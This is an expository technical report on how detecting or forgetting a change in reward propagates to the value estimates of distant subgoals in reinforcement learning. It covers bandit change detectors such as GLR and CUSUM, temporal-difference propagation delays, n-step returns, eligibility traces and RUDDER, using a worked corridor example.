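# Can detecting a change in reward update the values of distant subgoals?

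## Rewards, stored values and the question of distance

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may be a program or a robot, and psychologists use the same mathematics to model people and animals. Most useful actions bring no immediate reward. A chess program, for example, gets its reward when the game ends, perhaps thirty moves after the one that decided it. So the agent keeps estimates of how much reward each situation tends to lead to and uses them to evaluate its intermediate steps.

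Rewards can change after an agent has learned its value estimates. Statisticians have good methods for detecting such changes, and simpler methods gradually reduce the weight of old rewards in the average. Researchers developed both mainly on tasks where every action is rewarded immediately. Their effect is less obvious for a subgoal, which is a situation many steps before the reward that is worth reaching only because of what comes later. A subgoal's distance $k$ is the number of steps from it to the reward. The question is whether detecting a change in the reward, or forgetting the old reward, corrects the agent's estimate for a subgoal at large $k$.

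### A key, a corridor and a chest

In a small example task, a key lies at the start of a corridor and a locked chest stands at the end. The agent picks up the key, takes eight steps along the corridor and opens the chest, which makes ten actions. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Counting back from the reward, opening the chest is step $k = 1$ and picking up the key is step $k = 10$. The agent repeats the task until its estimates have settled. Then the reward for opening the chest drops to 0 and stays there.

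*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal description of such a task, the Markov decision process. Its parts are easy to identify in the corridor.

A state $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$ is the agent's situation at step $t$: here, where it stands and whether it holds the key. An action $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$ is what it does next. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and in the corridor every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number the agent receives from the task at that step. An episode is one complete run,

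$$(s_1, a_1, r_1, \; s_2, a_2, r_2, \; \dots, \; s_H, a_H, r_H),$$

with $H = 10$ in the corridor. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $r$ at distance $k$ counts as $\gamma^{k-1} r$. Chen and colleagues need it for tasks that never end, where a sum of undiscounted rewards could grow without limit. They drop it when the number of steps is fixed, because the sum is then finite. The corridor has ten steps, so $\gamma = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

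Dropping the discount has a second advantage, which is that the correct revision has the same size at every distance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the chest would be worth only $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ from where the key lies, so a change in the chest's reward would matter less there. With $\gamma = 1$, if a method does well at $k = 1$ and badly at $k = 10$, the difference is due to the method.

### From reward to value

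The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it under its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{H} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in its list of practical pitfalls. For example, picking up the key has a reward of 0, but the state just before the agent picks it up has a value of 1, all of which comes from the chest.

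Nobody has to add up whole episodes to get these numbers. The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the value of the state after it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\right].$$

The average is over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow. In the corridor, only one action and one next state are possible at each step, so the equation becomes $V_k = r_k + V_{k-1}$, where $V_k$ is the value of the state at distance $k$, $r_k$ is the reward of the step there, and $V_0 = 0$ because the episode is over. Working back from the chest gives $V_1 = 1 + 0 = 1$, then $V_2 = 0 + 1 = 1$, and so on to $V_{10} = 1$. If the chest's reward changes from 1 to 0, the same ten additions give 0 for every state.

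So the true value of the key falls to 0 on the same day as the chest's reward. The Bellman equation describes these true values, but a learning agent has only estimates, $\hat V$, and needs a procedure for improving them.

The most common procedure uses the prediction error. After each step the agent compares its estimate for the state it has just left with what it has learned since, namely the reward it received plus its estimate for the state it has reached:

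$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

It then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error $\delta_t$ to the old estimate, $\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \hat V(s_t) + \alpha \delta_t$. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the corridor unless stated otherwise. On the first day the chest is empty, the agent opens it with an estimate of 1, receives 0, and the episode ends. The prediction error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, so the estimate at $k = 1$ drops from 1 to 0.9. The next day's error is $-0.9$, which lowers the estimate to 0.81.

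For every state except the last, this rule corrects one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. An agent can avoid bootstrapping by waiting until the episode ends and comparing each estimate with the reward it collected after that state, but then it learns nothing during the episode, and the method doesn't work for tasks that never end.

### Why agents store values, and how the values go stale

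In the corridor, an agent could do without stored values by keeping a map of the task and working back from the chest before every action, which takes ten additions. In larger tasks, this takes a lot of computation.

Take a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions. A full description of what leads to what needs one probability for every combination of state, action and next state, which is ten million numbers. A table with one value for each state and action needs ten thousand. Time is the other cost. Value iteration, a standard way to compute values from a description of the task, sweeps through the whole table and applies the Bellman equation to every entry, again and again. Chen and colleagues show that the number of sweeps it takes to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ is at most

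$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\text{initial error}}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting an initial error of 1 to 0.01 can take about 460 sweeps, each over ten million transitions. An agent that has stored the results looks up ten numbers and takes the action with the largest. People seem to save computation in a similar way. According to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, an article on antidepressants, they tend to prefer the kind of learning that needs less computation when computing resources are scarce or when accuracy gains them little.

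A stored value can remain in use after the facts that made it correct have changed. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that rewards and transitions stay the same over time. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) drop that assumption and give every episode its own reward function and transition rule, and therefore its own true values. They study tasks that stay fixed for a stretch of episodes, change abruptly at an unknown moment, and then stay fixed again. The corridor is about the simplest case, with a single change at a single step. Right after the change, the agent's ten estimates are still excellent estimates of the old task's values, but each differs from the new task's value by 1.

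Chen and colleagues give a bound for two tasks that differ only in their rewards, which limits how wrong a stale value can be. If no single reward differs by more than $\Delta$, the value of a state under any fixed policy differs by at most $\Delta / (1 - \gamma)$. Even a small change in reward can therefore cause a large error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a drop of 0.1 in every reward, which might be hard to spot in noisy data, can leave stored values wrong by 10.

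Staleness is awkward to deal with because a stored value is only a number. The 1 at the key doesn't record that it came from the chest. An agent with two corridors, one ending in a chest and the other in a pile of coins, might store a 1 at the start of each, and it couldn't tell from the numbers alone which one depends on the chest.

### Noticing, carrying and acting

To stop picking up a useless key, the agent has to notice that the chest's reward has changed, update its estimates for earlier steps to reflect the change, and act on the revised estimates. A method can do one of these well and leave the others undone, so it helps to judge them separately.

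#### Noticing

If the chest always gave a reward of exactly 1, a single 0 would show that the reward had changed. If it instead gives 1 on 80% of days, three empty chests in a row have a probability of only $0.2^3 = 0.008$, but over a thousand days such a streak should occur about eight times by chance. A change detector is a statistical test for distinguishing these streaks from real changes. It keeps a history of observations and raises an alarm when their average seems to have shifted. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires a detector to have a low probability of a false alarm over the whole run and a short delay between the change and the alarm. These requirements conflict, since a test that needs stronger evidence takes longer to raise an alarm.

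A forgetting rule works without an alarm. It gives old data less weight, or discards everything outside a recent window, whether or not anything has changed. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) similarly distinguishes active methods, which try to detect changes, from passive ones, which adapt without recognizing them. The constant step size in the corridor is already a mild forgetting rule: with $\alpha = 0.1$, an old estimate at the chest keeps less than a tenth of its weight after 22 further openings. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) uses "forgetting" more broadly, counting a restart after an alarm as one way to forget and windows and discounted averages as the other. The important distinction is whether the agent discards data *because* a test raised an alarm.

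A forgetting rule discards good data when nothing is changing, and as the *DARLING* paper points out, its performance depends on settings that encode prior knowledge about the changes, such as how often they come. A detector can work without that knowledge, but its alarm does not itself update any values. The DARLING method, for example, sets aside certain episodes for probing, takes random actions in them, and uses the results only to test for changes, not to update the learner's values. The tests affect those values only through a further rule that restarts the learner after an alarm.

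#### Carrying

Carrying means changing the estimate at $k = 10$ because of something that happened at $k = 1$. The main division here is between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free agent learns values directly from experience, with updates such as the prediction error rule, and keeps no description of how the task works. A model-based agent first learns which states follow which and how much reward each step gives, then computes values from that description.

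When the model-based agent finds the chest empty, it corrects one entry in its model and computes the new values from there. The model-free agent has no such entry to correct. The antidepressant article says that after a local change, a model-based agent needs only a little new experience, while a model-free agent has to relearn its entire value function. This is true in the corridor, where all ten values depend on the chest. It is too strong for a larger task, because states that never lead to the chest still have correct values. Whether and how quickly the correction reaches the states that do lead there depends on the method.

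The division is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. An agent can store values and keep a model, and occasionally use the model to update the stored values.

#### Acting

Whether correcting a stored value changes the agent's behaviour depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose that a coin worth 0.5 lies beside the key and that the agent can take only one. The agent picks up the key as long as the key's stored value is above 0.5, so a correction from 1 to 0.6 doesn't change its behaviour.

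Once the value drops below 0.5, an agent that always takes the better-looking option switches to the coin and never opens the chest again. If it learns only from the episodes it experiences, its estimate for the key then stays a little under 0.5. The correct value is 0, at least for an agent that still values the key only as a route to the chest, not for its own sake. The agent therefore behaves correctly even though its estimate is out of date. If someone later refills the chest, the agent gets no evidence of the change because it no longer opens the chest, so its choices also affect which changes it can detect.

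In a bandit task, an agent makes one choice per round and receives the reward immediately, so $k$ is always 1. No change in value has to be passed back to earlier steps, so researchers can study detecting a change in reward and acting on it on their own.

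## Change detection when every option pays directly

In a simpler version of the task, the chest is one of three, and the agent opens one per round, with no key or corridor. Each chest is one arm of a bandit. An arm's value is its average reward, which the agent can estimate by averaging the rewards it has received from that arm. When an arm's true average changes, the old rewards keep the estimate near the old value, so the agent should remove them from the average. Researchers score methods for doing this by their regret, the reward lost over a run compared with always choosing the arm that is currently best.

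### The GLR test

In *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) added a change detector to an algorithm that works well for bandits whose reward distributions don't change. Their algorithm, GLR-klUCB, keeps a separate list of rewards for each arm. In most rounds it pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). An arm's UCB is the highest average reward that is still plausible given its list. A short list leaves a wide range of plausible averages, so an arm with few pulls has a high bound and the agent tries it now and then.

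After each pull, the algorithm adds the reward to that arm's list and runs a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test on the list. The test cuts the list of $n$ rewards in two after the $s$-th reward and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single average does. For rewards between 0 and 1, the measure is the binary relative entropy,

$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x\,\big[\ln x - \ln y\big] + (1-x)\,\big[\ln(1-x) - \ln(1-y)\big],$$

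which is 0 when $x = y$ and grows as they move apart. Write $\hat\mu_{1:s}$ for the average of the first $s$ rewards, $\hat\mu_{s+1:n}$ for the average of the rest and $\hat\mu_{1:n}$ for the average of the whole list. The statistic is the largest value over all possible cuts:

$$\mathrm{GLR}(n) = \max_{s}\Big[\, s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s}, \hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n}, \hat\mu_{1:n}) \Big].$$

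The designer doesn't need to know when a change will come, how large it will be or what the arm paid before.

The algorithm raises an alarm when the statistic reaches the threshold $\ln(n^{1.5}/\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the false-alarm probability that the designer will accept, not the prediction error $\delta_t$. The threshold rises with $n$ because a longer list can be split in more places, which gives random variation more chances to look like a change. After an alarm, the algorithm empties the list and restarts the arm's average.

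### A drop from 0.8 to 0.4

Suppose an arm's average reward is 0.8 over 200 pulls and then drops to 0.4, and let $\delta = 0.01$. To see when the alarm should come, assume the averages before and after the drop are exactly 0.8 and 0.4. The best cut is then at the true change, $s = 200$.

After 43 more pulls the list has $n = 243$ rewards, and its overall average is

$$\hat\mu_{1:243} = \frac{200 \times 0.8 + 43 \times 0.4}{243} = 0.729.$$

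The two entropies are $\mathrm{kl}(0.8, 0.729) = 0.0135$ and $\mathrm{kl}(0.4, 0.729) = 0.2372$, so, keeping more digits than shown,

$$\mathrm{GLR}(243) = 200 \times 0.0135 + 43 \times 0.2372 = 12.90.$$

The threshold is $1.5 \ln 243 + \ln 100 = 12.84$, and the alarm goes off. One pull earlier the statistic was still just short:

| Pulls since the drop | Arm's overall average | GLR statistic | Threshold |
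|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.781 | 3.59 | 12.63 |
| 20 | 0.764 | 6.77 | 12.70 |
| 30 | 0.748 | 9.61 | 12.76 |
| 42 | 0.731 | 12.66 | 12.84 |
| 43 | 0.729 | 12.90 | 12.84 |

The overall average has barely moved by the time of the alarm. If another arm gives a reward of 0.6, an agent that compared plain averages would need 200 pulls of the worse arm before the two arms looked equal. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) uses this effect to construct hard cases for UCB, in which an arm keeps the highest bound after it has stopped being the best. The restart removes the problem, with the small drawback that it also discards the 43 rewards received after the drop, which reflect the arm's new value.

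Real rewards are noisy, so the alarm may come somewhat earlier or later than 43 pulls. The choice of threshold affects the delay more. Besson and colleagues recommend $\ln(n^{1.5}/\delta)$, based on simulations. The threshold for which they prove the false-alarm guarantee, which they call "a bit conservative", is much higher, about 45 at this list length. With that threshold, the same drop would take nearly 500 pulls to detect.

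### Small changes take much longer

Replacing $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ with $2(x-y)^2$, which is never larger, gives a cruder statistic that is easy to solve by hand. With $n_0$ pulls before a change of size $\Delta$ and $m$ pulls after it, the statistic is

$$2\Delta^2\,\frac{n_0\, m}{n_0 + m}.$$

In the example this is $64m/(200+m)$. It reaches 12.80 after 50 pulls, just under the threshold of 12.89, and crosses at the 51st.

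When $n_0$ is much larger than $m$, the fraction is close to $m$, so the alarm comes after $m \approx \text{threshold}/(2\Delta^2)$ pulls. This delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change. After 10,000 old pulls, the full formula gives a delay of 58 new pulls for a change of 0.4, 237 for 0.2, and about 1,020 for 0.1.

A change that comes after only a few pulls may go undetected, because the quadratic statistic stays below $2\Delta^2 n_0$ however many new pulls arrive. With only 20 old pulls before the drop from 0.8 to 0.4, the statistic can't exceed 6.4 if the observed rewards match their expected values. The threshold is already above 9, so in that case the alarm never goes off. Missing this change does little harm because new rewards soon outweigh the 20 old ones in the average.

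Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, proved guarantees of the same form that hold with high probability. They cover the GLR test and the generalized Shiryaev–Roberts (GSR) test, which adds up the evidence from all cuts where GLR takes the largest. If $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\beta$ is the threshold, the tests need more than $8\sigma^2\beta/\Delta^2$ old samples, and the main term of the bound on the delay is

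$$\frac{8\sigma^2 n_0\,\beta}{\Delta^2 n_0 - 8\sigma^2\beta}.$$

In their simulations the actual delays were well below this bound, but grew with the length of the run at the rate it predicts.

### Other ways to drop old rewards

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test also raises an alarm when it detects a change. In the version from *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2018), an arm's first rewards set a baseline. The test then adds up how far later rewards stray from it, less a small allowance, and raises the alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The usual forgetting rules are discounting, which shrinks the weight of every past reward by a constant factor each round, and sliding windows, which keep only the last $\tau$ rounds. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines,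 2008) showed that both can come close to the best achievable regret if the designer knows roughly how many changes to expect. That result treats the gaps between arms as fixed. The belief-inertia paper considers worst-case gaps and proves that sliding-window UCB then falls short of the best achievable rate for every window length, even with a single change.

### Arms the agent has stopped pulling

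In the example, the agent naturally kept pulling the arm whose reward dropped, because that arm used to be good. An arm that improves is harder to detect. Suppose an arm has averaged a reward of 0.2 over 200 pulls and its mean then rises to 0.6, while the arm the agent prefers averages 0.5. Swapping wins and losses turns this into the earlier example, so the test again needs 43 new pulls, but the agent has little reason to make them. A good algorithm for unchanging bandits pulls an inferior arm only on the order of $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds.

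Garivier and Moulines proved that no cleverness in the choice of arms gets around this. Let $R$ be an algorithm's expected regret on a stable task with $T$ rounds. Then there are tasks with at most two changes on which its expected regret is at least

$$C\,\frac{T}{R},$$

where $C$ depends on the reward distributions. (The theorem excludes algorithms that pull the inferior arm almost never or a large part of the time, but those do badly anyway.)

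Suppose the algorithm pulls the worst arm 100 times in 100,000 rounds. If the run is divided into blocks of 1,000 rounds, an average block contains one such pull. If that arm then becomes the best one for a single block, without the algorithm being told, one pull is too little evidence to reveal the change, and the algorithm loses reward for most of the block. With fewer pulls, the blocks can be longer and the losses larger. Pulling the worst arm adds regret on the stable task, so an algorithm with low regret there pulls it rarely and is slow to detect when it improves.

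Standard UCB's regret grows as $\ln T$ on the stable task, so its regret on the changing task is at least of order $T/\ln T$, which is nearly the worst possible. Any algorithm must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ on at least one of the two tasks.

The usual solution is forced exploration, in which the agent pulls every arm on a schedule, however good or bad the arm looks. In GLR-klUCB, forced pulls start out rare and become more frequent after each alarm, so the designer doesn't have to guess the number of changes. With three arms and 100,000 rounds, GLR-klUCB forces one pull of each arm every 161 rounds before the first alarm. The 43 pulls needed to reveal the improved arm would then take about 6,900 rounds, even though every pull gives its reward immediately.

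Forced pulls also reduce reward when the best arm hasn't changed. Besson and colleagues compared algorithms on randomly generated tasks with five arms and 20,000 rounds. klUCB, which has no change detector or forced exploration, had an average regret of 515, while GLR-klUCB with its full schedule of forced exploration had 611. With a tenth of the forced exploration, GLR-klUCB's regret fell to 252. Besson and colleagues suggest that the best arm never changed in some tasks, so the extra pulls brought no benefit.

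In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) lengthen the gaps between rounds of forced pulls as time passes since the last alarm. Their method also doesn't require knowing the number of changes, and in their simulations it generally beat exploring at a constant rate.

### Restarting one arm or all of them

After an alarm on one arm, a local restart empties only that arm's list, while a global restart empties every list. A global restart discards good data if only one arm has changed. If all arms changed together, it clears every stale average after a single alarm, while a local restart has to wait for a separate alarm on each arm.

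Besson and colleagues compared local and global restarts on a task where one arm changed at a time and on another where all three changed together. Over 100,000 rounds, regret on the first task was 1,403 with local restarts and 1,420 with global restarts, a difference far smaller than the spread of about 350 between runs. Global restarts did somewhat better when all arms changed, with a regret of 989 against 1,058, and also had lower regret on the random tasks, at 611 against 691. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* uses global restarts, on the grounds that selective resets should help only if the designer knows in advance what kind of changes to expect.

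Global restarts do so well partly because an agent can relearn a bandit quickly. It can try every arm again within a few rounds and soon identify the clearly bad ones.

### How good detectors are now

Some methods have attractive theory but hardly work as detectors. According to the paper on detection-augmented bandits, the detection test in MASTER, a general-purpose method from 2021, fails to trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds. The 2026 method DAL, by Gerogiannis and colleagues, uses GLR or GSR tests with forced exploration and a full reset. It beat earlier methods in simulations of nine kinds of bandit, including kinds where arms share parameters, so pulling one arm gives information about others.

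DAL still misses many changes. In one experiment the agent had 100 possible actions whose rewards depended on ten shared parameters, and the detectors used only data from the forced pulls. In runs of 50,000 rounds, DAL detected an average of 5.1 out of 9.3 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues then replaced the fixed rotation of forced pulls with a rule that gives more pulls to actions whose histories already show signs of change. Detections rose to 6.3 and the mean delay fell to 1,030 rounds, but regret stayed about the same. In runs of a million rounds, the new rule cut the mean delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and reduced regret by about 13%.

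Forgetting rules remain competitive when rewards drift constantly. In another of their experiments, the parameters behind the rewards changed slightly every round. DAL was compared with WeightUCB, which discounts old data and was given the true amount of variation as an input. DAL did better when the changes were small, but in linear bandits WeightUCB did better once the changes exceeded about 0.1 per round.

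### Why a restart is enough here

All of these methods benefit from an arm's rewards being direct samples of its value. A detector that finds a shift in the rewards has found a shift in the value, and the average of the new rewards is a correct new estimate. The agent can also sample any arm with a single pull, even one it has neglected for thousands of rounds, so a schedule of forced pulls can guarantee data on every arm.

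In the basic bandit, where each arm has its own average, the agent also needs to correct only the arm that changed. If one chest's average drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent's estimates for the other chests stay as accurate as before, because none of them depended on the 0.8. Detectors for multi-step tasks, such as DARLING by Gerogiannis and colleagues, apply the same kind of test to rewards, but in those tasks a reward is only one part of a state's value.

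## How a change in reward travels back one step at a time

In the corridor, the agent compares only the estimate at $k = 1$ with the chest's reward. It compares every other estimate with the one after it. Without a model to recompute the estimates from, the agent has to wait for the correction to pass back from one estimate to another.

Suppose the agent keeps walking the corridor every day, starting with all ten estimates at 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. On the first day the chest is empty, the estimate at $k = 1$ drops to 0.9. The estimate at $k = 2$ stays at 1 that day, because the agent updated it one step earlier, when the next estimate was still 1, and drops to 0.99 on the second day. The estimate at $k = 3$ first changes on the third day, to 0.999, and the key's estimate first changes on the tenth day, by $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory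 of Emotion* (2018) describes the same delay in SARSA, a standard one-step method that needs some repetition before a delayed signal reaches earlier actions.

### The share that has arrived

Write $c_k(m)$ for the share of the change that has reached distance $k$ after $m$ episodes. The stale estimate there is then $1 - c_k(m)$, and the update rule becomes

$$c_k(m+1) = (1-\alpha)\,c_k(m) + \alpha\,c_{k-1}(m),$$

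with $c_0 = 1$, because the value after the end of the episode is always correct.

Coin tosses follow the same equation. Toss a coin once per episode, with probability $\alpha$ of heads, and ask how likely it is that at least $k$ heads have come up. After $m+1$ tosses there are two ways to have at least $k$: the last toss was tails and there were already $k$, or it was heads and there were already at least $k-1$. The two quantities also start from the same values, so they are always equal:

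$$c_k(m) = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,\alpha) \ge k\big) = \sum_{j=k}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the shares are:

| Episodes since the change | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% | 57% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 55% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

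The estimate at the chest makes half its correction in 7 episodes and nine tenths in 22. The estimate at the key takes 97 and 140 episodes. If the coin worth 0.5 is again beside the key, the agent walks to an empty chest 97 times before it prefers the coin, even though its estimate at $k = 1$ fell below 0.5 within the first 7 episodes.

The order of the updates makes little difference. If the agent saved them until the end of each episode and worked backwards from the chest, the key's estimated value would still take 88 episodes to get halfway to its new level. Most of the delay comes from each update moving an estimate only a tenth of the way towards the next one.

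A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the key's value gets halfway to its new level in 19 episodes, and with $\alpha = 1$ it gets all the way in exactly 10. But if the chest normally gives a reward of 1 on 80% of days, the estimate at $k = 1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.09 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.23 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and with $\alpha = 1$ it equals the last reward.

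These numbers disagree with the well-known claim in *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) that one-step learning needs a number of updates that is exponential in the delay. Their theorem concerns the first update to reach a state, which is $\alpha^k$ times the reward in this report's notation for distance. The first updates in the corridor match this, but later episodes bring much larger ones. With a fixed step size, each extra step of distance adds $1/\alpha = 10$ episodes on average, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $k$. *RUDDER* acknowledges that a single repeated path behaves differently, but sets that case aside to study random paths. Random paths do slow the correction, since each state gets only some of the visits.

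### The prediction error shrinks on the way

An agent could also look for the change in its prediction errors, which it computes at every step anyway. At distance $k$ the error is the difference between two neighbouring estimates, so it depends on how much more of the change has reached $k-1$ than $k$. If the reward dropped by $\Delta$, the size of the error after $m$ episodes is

$$|\delta_k| = \Delta \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,\alpha) = k-1\big).$$

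At the chest this starts at $\Delta$ and shrinks by a tenth per episode. Further back, it starts at zero, rises to a peak and fades again:

| Distance | Largest error, as a share of the change | Episode in which it first peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 39% | 10 |
| 5 | 21% | 40 |
| 10 | 14% | 90 |
| 100 | 4% | 990 |

Over all episodes, though, the errors add up to the same total at every distance. Each update moves the estimate by $\alpha$ times the error, and the estimate has to move by $\Delta$ in total, so the errors must sum to $\Delta/\alpha$. Here that sum is 10, and it accumulates mostly in the first few weeks for the chest and over several months for the key.

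This is a problem for a change detector that monitors the errors. For example, a CUSUM test might subtract an allowance of 0.2 from each error and raise an alarm when the running total passes 3. At the chest, the first five errors are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. They add up to 3.1 after the allowance is subtracted, so the alarm goes off in the fifth episode. At the key, no error exceeds 0.14, so the total stays at 0 and the alarm never goes off, even with no noise and unlimited episodes. The same is true at every distance of 6 or more.

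With a slack of 0.05, the detector does detect the change at the key, but only in the 103rd episode, compared with the fourth at the chest. By then, 57% of the correction has reached the key without the detector. Whether such a small slack is practical depends on where the noise comes from. The estimates between the chest and the key smooth out noise from the chest, but not noise that arises beside the key, for example if picking up the key sometimes leads to a different corridor.

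Discounting shrinks the signal further by multiplying both the estimate and the error at distance $k$ by $\gamma^{k-1}$, but it doesn't change the timing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 0.39 at the key, which reduces the largest error there from 14% of the change to about 5%.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The agent can skip some of the intermediate estimates by collecting several rewards before it uses a stored value. An $n$-step return is

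$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n}),$$

and the agent moves $\hat V(s_t)$ towards it by a fraction $\alpha$. If the episode ends within those $n$ steps, the last term is 0. On the first day with an empty chest, a five-step method therefore corrects the last five estimates, all by the same amount. The key's estimate depends on the one at $k = 5$, so the change reaches it in two jumps. In the coin-toss formula, the number of heads needed falls from $k$ to $k/n$, rounded up:

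| Steps in the return | Episodes for half the correction at the key |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 7 |

An agent that doesn't bootstrap at all learns from the total reward to the end of the episode, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the Monte Carlo target. Here that equals the ten-step return, and every state gets halfway in 7 episodes. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, show that if the estimates don't change during an episode, a state's Monte Carlo error is the discounted sum of the one-step errors from that state onwards. On the first bad day, the one-step errors from the key onwards are nine zeros followed by a $-1$. One-step learning updates the key's value using only the first zero, while Monte Carlo learning uses the sum of all ten errors.

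Eligibility traces get a similar effect without waiting for the episode to end. Each state has a trace, which the agent sets to 1 on a visit and multiplies by $\gamma\lambda$ at every later step, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. When a prediction error occurs, the agent updates every state in proportion to its trace:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,z_t(s).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is one-step learning, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gives the Monte Carlo update in the corridor. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the method's target is an average of all the $n$-step returns, with weights proportional to $\lambda^{n-1}$. The lecture slides *Eligibility traces* call this average the λ-return.

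With $\lambda = 0.9$, the first empty chest lowers the key's estimate by $0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.039$, and the estimate takes 15 episodes to make half the correction. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first drop is only 0.0002. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this exponential decay a weakness of traces. They add that one version, Watkins's Q(λ), clears all traces whenever the agent tries an action it doesn't currently rate best. If that happens at one step in ten, a trace set at the key has only a 39% chance of lasting through the nine remaining actions.

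### What the faster methods cost

Longer returns are noisier. If every step's reward has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a return from the key sums ten such draws, so its standard deviation is about $3.2\sigma$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues analyse the same problem in larger tasks. Under Monte Carlo learning, a single random step adds variance to every earlier state that can lead to it, and the number of such states can at first grow exponentially with the delay.

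Sutton and Barto compared the methods on random walks, in which the agent moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. With five states, one-step learning was consistently more accurate than Monte Carlo learning over the first 100 episodes. With 19 states, intermediate values of $n$ were most accurate over the first 10 episodes. Both experiments tested learning from scratch, with rewards that never changed.

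One of their exercises helps explain why a late change in reward is different. A driver who can predict the journey home well moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. One-step learning works well here because the new estimates can build on those from the highway onwards, which are still good. In the corridor, the reward changes at the far end, so the key's estimate has to build on nine others that are also out of date.

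The corridor calculation supports this even after allowing for noise. With noise on all ten steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the key's estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of $0.43\sigma$ under one-step learning and $0.73\sigma$ under Monte Carlo learning. Lowering the Monte Carlo step size to about 0.036 makes the two equally noisy. Monte Carlo learning then takes 19 episodes to make half the correction at the key, about a fifth of the 97 that one-step learning takes. A single corridor favours Monte Carlo learning somewhat, because it has no merging routes. Where routes merge, one-step learning can pool what the agent has learned on all of them.

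RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the reward itself to the actions that raise the expected total. A neural network learns to predict an episode's total reward from its sequence of states and actions, and each action is then rewarded by how much it changes that prediction. If the agent sometimes leaves the key behind, picking it up raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so that action receives the reward directly and its distance is effectively 1. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than eligibility traces. But the network also learns its predictions from old episodes. After the chest is emptied, RUDDER would keep rewarding the agent for picking up the key until the network had learned that such episodes now end without a reward.

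### When the average reward changes

Some tasks never end, and for these an agent can measure rewards against their long-run average. Suppose that opening the chest takes the agent straight back to the key, so that it walks the same ten-step loop forever. A reward of 1 per loop gives an average of $\bar r = 0.1$ per step. The prediction error becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t - \bar r + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

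and the values now measure how much better or worse a state is than average.

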